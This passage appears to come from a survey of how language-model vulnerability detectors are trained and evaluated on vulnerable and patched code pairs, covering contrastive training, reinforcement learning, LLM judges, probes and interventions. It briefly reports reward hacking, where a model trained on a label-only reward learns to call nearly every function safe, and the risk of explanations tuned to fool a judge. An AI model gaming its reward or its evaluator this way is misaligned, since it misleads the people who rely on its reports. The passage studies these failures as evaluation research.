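On the main test, PatchCon gives the two programs in a pair different verdicts more often than DELTA does, but it is right in 73% of those cases, compared with 77% for DELTA. PatchCon does worse on the 111 new pairs. It still gets the most pairs right, 18, which Lu and colleagues describe as the best discrimination, but it also reverses the verdicts on 12. Its net score is 5.4%, half that of the other two contrastive methods. Coin tosses would split 30 pairs at least this unevenly about 36% of the time, so the result is little evidence that PatchCon can recognise new fixes. The sample is also too small to establish that PatchCon is worse than DELTA.

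Part of the higher score on the main test comes from vulnerabilities that also appear in the training data. Lu and colleagues made that test set by splitting the data at random, so other functions repaired under the same CVE could be in the training data. PatchCon got 37.3% of pairs right when the CVE was in the training data and 24.0% when it was not. Every pair in both tests comes from the Linux kernel, so neither measures performance on an unseen project.

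Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without fix pairs in training, the net score was 2.1%. With fix pairs and the longer input of 2,048 tokens, but no contrastive loss, it was 14.6%. Adding the contrastive loss raised pair-correct from 23.8% to 27.1%, but the net score fell slightly, from 14.6% to 14.1%. The net score rose to 20.6% only when they also doubled the weight of fix pairs.

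These comparisons come from one training run per setting. A 1,024-token input gave fewer correct pairs than a 512-token input, an odd result that suggests some differences are due to chance in training. The benefit of including fix pairs looks much more certain than the benefit of the contrastive loss.

#### Reinforcement learning

A reasoning model can learn from its own attempts instead of from fixed examples. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B on pairs and released the resulting model as OpenVul. Their test set has 985 pairs from commits later than those in the training data, but they did not hold out whole projects.

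The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several answers from the model for the same program and gives each a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and gets +1 while the others get −1, the right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all four answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that program.

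Li and colleagues score the model's explanation, as in CORRECT. They count a flag only if the model reports the known flaw, so a false alarm about something else in the repaired version doesn't lower the score. Their pair-correct score is therefore not comparable with PatchCon's, but a guessing model's net score is still zero.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | P-C | P-R | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 7.5% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
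| Fine-tuning on correct reasoning | 15.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| The same, then preference training | 16.9% | 4.1% | 12.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the label only | 11.5% | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with a detailed reward | 21.1% | 5.1% | 16.0% |

Fine-tuning on correct reasoning brought the largest single gain. DPO, the preference training in the third row, uses a different kind of pair, made up of a good and a bad answer about the same program. The detailed reward in the last row gives credit for identifying the kind of weakness, locating it and explaining it.

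Simpler rewards failed. When Li and colleagues based the reward only on identifying the correct kind of weakness, the model learned to call nearly every function safe. Half the programs are repaired, so "safe" is often correct, and it is a much easier answer than correctly naming a flaw. Rewarding the label alone made the model perform worse than it had before reinforcement learning. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scoring requires a correct explanation and the training did not.

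Models fine-tuned on a stronger model's successful analyses got three times as many pairs right as models fine-tuned on explanations that the stronger model wrote after seeing the answer. The models trained on these after-the-fact explanations also invented CVE numbers and reported flaws that were not in the code. TrapEval used explanations of this kind, so its results probably understate what training with reasoning can achieve.

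Putting both versions of a function into the same training batch barely raised pair-correct, from 18.77% to 18.90%, or about one more pair out of 985. Li and colleagues report a larger gain, from 16.02% to 17.07%, after removing the easiest and hardest pairs. GRPO only compares answers about the same program, so sharing a batch doesn't directly reward the model for telling the two versions apart. A reward that depends on both verdicts would be a better test of whether pairing helps.

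The model may also learn to write explanations that its judge scores highly even when they are wrong. *VULPO* (2025), an earlier method of this kind, used the same language model as the judge for both the reward and the final score. When Li and colleagues rescored their final model with a different judge, pair-correct fell only from 21.1% to 20.9%.

### Better analysis or a new cue

A gain on pairs can mean that a model analyses code better, or that it has learned to recognise signs of a repair. Testing on new vulnerabilities does not fully distinguish the two, because it exposes memorisation, such as PatchCon's advantage on familiar CVEs, but not reliance on a cue that many repairs share. Developers in every C project repair flaws by adding checks, so Rule B, which trusts any check before the copy, would work on new vulnerabilities and in new projects. Risse and Böhme's Algorithm 1 could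 separate familiarity with one edit from general robustness because it tested on different edits. Fix pairs do not allow the same comparison if most of them contain the same kind of change.

Unrelated harmless functions provide a better test, because a model that has learned to find flaws should also flag vulnerable functions more often than these. TrapEval's verdict-only models trained on pairs flagged 75.7% of the unrelated functions, almost as often as the vulnerable ones (76.2%), but only 61.0% of the repaired versions. This pattern would be expected if the models had learned to recognize signs of repair. They may also have been flagging unfamiliar code by default, since their training included no unrelated functions. Neither PatchCon nor OpenVul has published results on unrelated functions.

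Some of the evidence is more encouraging. PatchCon got 33% of pairs right when the patch changed one or two lines and 21% when it changed more than ten. A detector that relied mainly on how much code a fix adds should do better on larger patches, though one added `if` could still be the cue. OpenVul has to name the actual flaw in the vulnerable version, which requires more than a vague sense that the code looks unrepaired. However, Li and colleagues extract the surrounding code separately for each version, so the context could reveal the label, as in JitVul.

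The most direct test would apply the four-cell design before and after training on pairs. If training lowers the flag rate as much for the version with the useless limit of 640 as for the repaired version, the model has learned to respond to the presence of a check instead of comparing the limit with the buffer size.

A test that is easier to run is a cue-only baseline, such as a word-count classifier trained on the same pairs as the detector. The studies of TrapEval, PatchCon and OpenVul report neither test.

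## Whether a correct pair was correct for the right reason

Suppose a model flags the unchecked `store_name` because `src` might be null, then clears the repaired version because it "validates its input". The pair counts as correct, although the model did not detect the overflow and `src` could be null in both versions. Conversely, when a model flags both versions, its internal representations may still differ in a way that would reveal which one has the flaw. Verdicts alone cannot reveal either case, so some researchers also examine the model's explanations or its internal activity.

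### Requiring the known flaw in the explanation

In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) count a pair as correct only if the model reports the known flaw in the vulnerable version and does not report it in the patched one. Their tool, Creed, prompts a language model to identify what a function does, what its developer assumed, whether those assumptions are reasonable and when they would fail. One test function, which handles sign-ins, returns the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password so that attackers cannot learn who has an account. But it hashes the password only if the account exists, and the extra delay reveals that it does. Creed reported this flaw, but none of the four methods compared with it did.

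The test set has 50 functions in 10 programming languages drawn from vulnerabilities published between September 2025 and March 2026. Only 10 of the flaws are memory errors, so the results are not specific to C and C++. Liu and Böhme selected functions with PrimeVul's two labelling rules, then read 60 of them and rejected 10 that did not contain the flaw.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reports, and GPT-5.4 judged each finding against the CVE description, the commit message and the patch. A finding matches if it gives the same root cause and conditions for an attack. Liu and Böhme checked every match GPT-5.4 accepted and found one mistake. The table gives numbers of pairs and omits the method RepoAudit, which supports only two of the 50 flaws.

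| Method | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Findings per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial (four agents) | 20 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 27 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Extended thinking | 26 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 7.7 |
| Creed | 33 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 6.2 |

Extended thinking found the known flaw in 34 vulnerable functions, seven more than the step-by-step prompt. But it also reported the same flaw in 10 patched functions, so it got one fewer pair right. Creed's lead of six pairs over the step-by-step prompt is uncertain, because it would be significant under McNemar's test only if Creed got every pair right that the step-by-step prompt did.

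Creed's 66% is far above the 6% to 25% that models scored with yes-or-no verdicts, but the difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap. Creed reports about six findings per function, so it would flag nearly every patched version in a yes-or-no test. Here, as in CORRECT, a finding on the patched version counts against Creed only if it repeats the known flaw. This leniency is partly justified because some of the other findings are real vulnerabilities. When Liu and Böhme inspected Creed's first finding for each vulnerable function, 23 described the known flaw, 14 described other real vulnerabilities, and 13 were false alarms. In 10 of the false alarms, a caller or another function already prevented the problem.

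In a blind check of 50 findings, the judge's only disagreements with two human annotators were two findings that it rejected and they accepted. A wrong rejection lowers the score on a vulnerable version, so Liu and Böhme describe their recall as a lower bound, but on a patched version it hides a repeated false alarm and can make a pair count as correct even though both versions were flagged. Liu and Böhme checked all the accepted matches but only a sample of the rejected ones, so Creed's pair-correct score could be too high or too low.

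### How a judge can err

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, estimate how often a correct verdict has a wrong explanation. (This is not the team behind PatchCon.) They tested ten language models on 114 vulnerabilities and their patches, and used GPT-5 to compare each stated cause with a human-checked description of the flaw. GPT-5 judged the stated cause wrong in 30% of the correct verdicts. In one example, the real flaw was a call to `strncpy` that reads past the end of a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the function but blamed a later call to `sprintf`, and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice.

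The 30% figure depends on the judge's accuracy. Lu and colleagues reviewed 200 of the judge's acceptances and 200 of its rejections, and found errors in 1.5% of the acceptances and 9% of the rejections. If these errors were spread evenly across correct and wrong verdicts, the corrected figure would be 29%. But the explanation behind a wrong verdict is usually easy to reject, so the mistaken rejections may mostly involve correct verdicts. If all of them did, the figure would be about 21%.

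Every model explained both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of pairs. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model that identifies a flaw fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. This doesn't follow, because the 30% is a share of all pairs, including those in which the model missed the flaw. For example, a model that correctly explained the flaw in 40% of pairs and both versions in 28% would have understood the patch for 70% of the flaws it found.

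OpenVul's pair score also comes from a judge, which gets different instructions for the two versions. For vulnerable code, Li and colleagues tell the judge to accept an explanation whose root cause "aligns" with the known one. For patched code, they tell it to count an error only if the explanation gives exactly the same root cause, and to excuse one that is merely similar. A model that wrote the same vague warning about both versions could therefore get credit for both. A guessing model's net score is zero only if the judge applies the same standard to both versions. Researchers could check this by giving the judge each accepted explanation again, presented as a report on the patched version. If the standard is the same, the judge should count every one as an error.

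The same model can get very different results under the two kinds of scoring. In Li and colleagues' own test, OpenVul had a net score of 16% and reported the known flaw in both versions for 5% of pairs. When Cichoń and Dmitruk asked the released model for yes-or-no verdicts, it had a net score of 3% and flagged both versions for 93% of pairs. The code, prompts and surrounding context also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

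Scoring rules for patched code also vary within the CORRECT framework, which has a strict mode and a lenient one. *VulInstruct* (2025), a method that gives models security rules drawn from past vulnerabilities, uses the lenient mode.

A weak judge can inflate the results much more than its error rate suggests, because correct explanations are rare. Li and colleagues checked judgements of 400 answers that Qwen3-4B gave about vulnerable code. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 of them (15%), mostly answers that named the right kind of flaw but explained it wrongly. The judge they chose, gpt-oss-120b, made one mistake. In a sample of 400 answers from Qwen3-4B, 138 flagged the code and only about 15 gave the real cause. Adding 59 false acceptances would raise the number of answers counted as correct explanations about fivefold. Li and colleagues report no such check for patched code, where the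 judge's instructions are different.

#### Checking the steps

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) depends less on a judge. Its system, VERA, makes a model fill in a structured record of the pointers in a function, each operation that reserves, frees or uses memory, and the state of the memory after that operation. Ordinary software then checks most of the record against the code, for example whether a `free` that the model mentions exists. Language models handle the parts that need interpretation.

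Hu and colleagues found errors about equally often in the records for right and wrong verdicts. For example, 39% of the records in each group contained an incorrect state change. They conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But when accuracy on pairs is close to 50%, luck largely determines which verdicts are right, so we should expect similar error rates. VERA also counts errors that may not affect the verdict, such as omitting a variable.

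The comparison within pairs is more informative. In 32% of 777 pairs, the records for the two versions contained exactly the same errors. One would expect this if the models were responding mainly to code that the versions share.

Hu and colleagues also report that a model judge found nothing wrong in 87% of the cases where VERA detected an error. However, the judge read free-form explanations, while VERA checked records that the models wrote separately, so some of the errors may have appeared only in the records.

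A model's explanation may be accurate without being the reason for its verdict. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's prompt format, the verdict goes on the first line and the justification follows, so a model without a separate reasoning stage produces its verdict before it writes any reasons. Researchers can test an explanation by changing the code it refers to. If the explanation is that `store_name` is dangerous because nothing limits `len`, adding an effective limit should reverse the verdict, but adding a null check for `src` should not.

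### What a working attack adds

A model can also support its verdict with an input that triggers the flaw. If its 200-byte message crashes the unchecked `store_name`, we know the flaw is real without having to interpret an explanation. If the same message does not crash the patched version, the crash probably came from the flaw that the patch removed.

As Hu and colleagues point out, running the tested program confirms that a bug exists, not that the model's reasoning is sound. A tool that sends random messages could find the same crash. A model could also misdiagnose the bug as a null pointer error, send a few long messages as routine tests and trigger the actual bug, an overflow, by accident.

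The model has no equivalent way to demonstrate that the patched version is safe. A failed attack rules out only that attack, as with ARVO's crash tests. More failed attempts are better evidence, but only about the kinds of input tried. For a function as small as `store_name`, a mathematical proof could rule out the overflow for every `len`, but such proofs are much harder for large programs. If an attack crashes the patched version, the benchmark's "safe" label is wrong.

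Many flaws also produce no crash. Someone would have to measure response times to demonstrate the sign-in flaw. Li and colleagues used a judge partly because vulnerabilities are hard to reproduce and often depend on particular software versions.

### What a probe can find inside a model

When a language model processes code, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers to see what information they contain. Cichoń and Dmitruk averaged the activations over all the tokens in a function, which gives one list, *h*, for each layer. Their probe was a logistic regression trained to predict whether the function was vulnerable. It learns a list of weights, *w*, with one weight for each number in *h*, and a constant, *b*, and gives the function the score *w·h + b*.

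The probe ranks a pair correctly if the vulnerable version gets the higher score. Writing *h⁺* for the vulnerable version and *h⁻* for the repaired one, this happens when

*w·(h⁺ − h⁻) > 0*

The constant cancels, and so does everything the two averages share. The probe therefore only has to detect the direction of the change.

To test the probe on new code, Cichoń and Dmitruk divided the projects into five groups (folds), then trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each fold had been tested. All the pairs from a project stay in the same fold, so project-specific functions or coding style can't help the probe. It can still rely on habits that many projects share, such as repairing flaws by adding checks.

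The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly. The word-frequency classifier gives rare words more weight. The probe's result for all pairs covers six models, and its other two results are medians across 67 models.

| Pairs | Probe | Word frequencies | Always choosing the shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 564 with lengths within 5% | 0.78 | 0.64 | at least 0.78 |
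| 125 in which the patch removed code | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |

The six models' own verdicts ranked 0.50 to 0.57 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, counting ties as half. The probe did much better, but it was trained on labelled pairs and the models were not. The word-frequency classifier is a fairer comparison because it had the same training as the probe. The probe beat it by 0.14 on the length-matched pairs, but the shorter-version rule did at least as well as the probe there.

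Accuracy falls to 0.55 on pairs in which the patch removed code. This is close to chance, since the uncertainty with 125 pairs is about nine points either way. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probe depends on code that patches add. A probe that measured only length would have scored near zero on these pairs, so this one must use something else as well. It may recognise added checks and find none here. It may instead detect some flaws correctly but lose the benefit because it also tends to judge shorter code as flawed.

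Weighting lengthened and shortened pairs equally, as in the tests for length, helps separate the two effects. The overall results imply that the probe ranks about 0.85 of the lengthened pairs correctly. Its average across the two groups is then 0.70, compared with 0.61 for word frequencies and 0.50 for the shorter-version rule. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the patch beyond the direction of the length change. But if removals tend to be smaller than additions, rough information about length could produce part of the probe's advantage.

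#### Information that the model may not use

A model's activations contain a lot of information about the text it has read, much of it irrelevant to any particular answer. A probe could probably learn to detect whether a function contains a `for` loop, but this would not show that loops affect the model's verdict. The probe is trained to find the combination of activations that best predicts the label, even if no later part of the model uses that combination.

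The results give some reason to doubt that the models use this information. The probe was about equally accurate for Qwen3-14B, whose verdicts had a net score of 14%, and for Llama-3.1-8B, whose net score was 0.3%. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tried an activation oracle, an add-on trained to answer questions in words about a model's activations. It ranked only 43% to 52% of the pairs correctly and barely responded to added checks. They did not probe a network with random weights, which would show how much of the probe's success comes from the text itself rather than from what the models have learned.

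To test whether a model uses the information, researchers would have to change its activations and see whether its verdict changes. They could run the model on the vulnerable version and shift its activations along the direction *w* until the probe's score equals that of the repaired version:

*h′ = h⁺ + [(w·h⁻ − w·h⁺)/(w·w)] w*

The shift along *w* leaves every component at right angles to *w* unchanged. If the model then labels the vulnerable version safe more often, and an equally large shift in a random direction doesn't have this effect, the model's verdict can depend on the information along *w*. Shifting both versions by the same amount would be a weaker test because it might change only how often the model flags code overall.

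A second experiment would remove the component along *w* from both versions. If the model normally relies on that component, its net score should fall. Qwen3-14B would suit this test better than Llama-3.1-8B, whose net score is already too close to zero to fall much. Cichoń and Dmitruk tried neither intervention, though they cite studies in which similar changes affected how truthfully models answered.

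Even if an intervention succeeded, the direction might represent the presence of a check rather than the flaw. Running the existing probe on the version of `store_name` with the limit of 640 could distinguish these possibilities. If the probe scores that version like the repaired one, it has learned to detect checks, whether or not they work.

### Can behaviour establish reasoning?

Huang and colleagues define reliance on surface patterns entirely by a model's behaviour in tests involving patched code, patch size and harmless edits, so the claim that a model relies on them can be tested. It is harder to say whether a model that passed every such test would be reasoning.

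The main objection is that any finite set of answers fits more than one rule. A model could judge even the version with the limit of 640 correctly by comparing the number in the `if` with the number in the square brackets, without connecting either to memory. Writing the buffer as `name[8 * 8]` might expose this rule, but a slightly better rule would still give the right answer. Explanations don't solve the problem, because training can shape them too. OpenVul, for example, learned from rewards for explanations that a judge accepted. On this view, experiments can rule out particular cues but can never show that no shortcut remains.

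The opposing argument is that, by this standard, a teacher could never find out whether a student understands buffer overflows either. Teachers set new problems, and the more they set, the fewer shortcuts fit them all. Suppose a program generates variants of `store_name` with buffer sizes and limits between 1 and 1,000. That gives a million combinations, even before it changes the names, the types or the position of the check. A model could hardly have memorised them all, and a rule that works for every combination has to compare the two numbers in some form. Such a rule is not a shortcut in the sense used here, because its answer depends on whether the flaw is present. Internal evidence can't replace behavioural evidence either, because intervening on a model's internals is informative only if it changes the model's answers.

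The second argument is convincing for programs like those in the test. If a model judged 300 randomly chosen variants without a mistake, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on that kind of variant was below about 1%. But this would be little evidence that it could judge a flaw that arises when two functions share a buffer, because none of the variants contains one. Whether it could depends on how it compares limits with buffer sizes. Internal evidence could help, for instance if interventions showed that the same part of the model makes this comparison in both kinds of code. Without such evidence, perfect answers on the variants would justify concluding that the model compares limits with buffer sizes in functions like `store_name`, but not that it reasons about memory safety in general.
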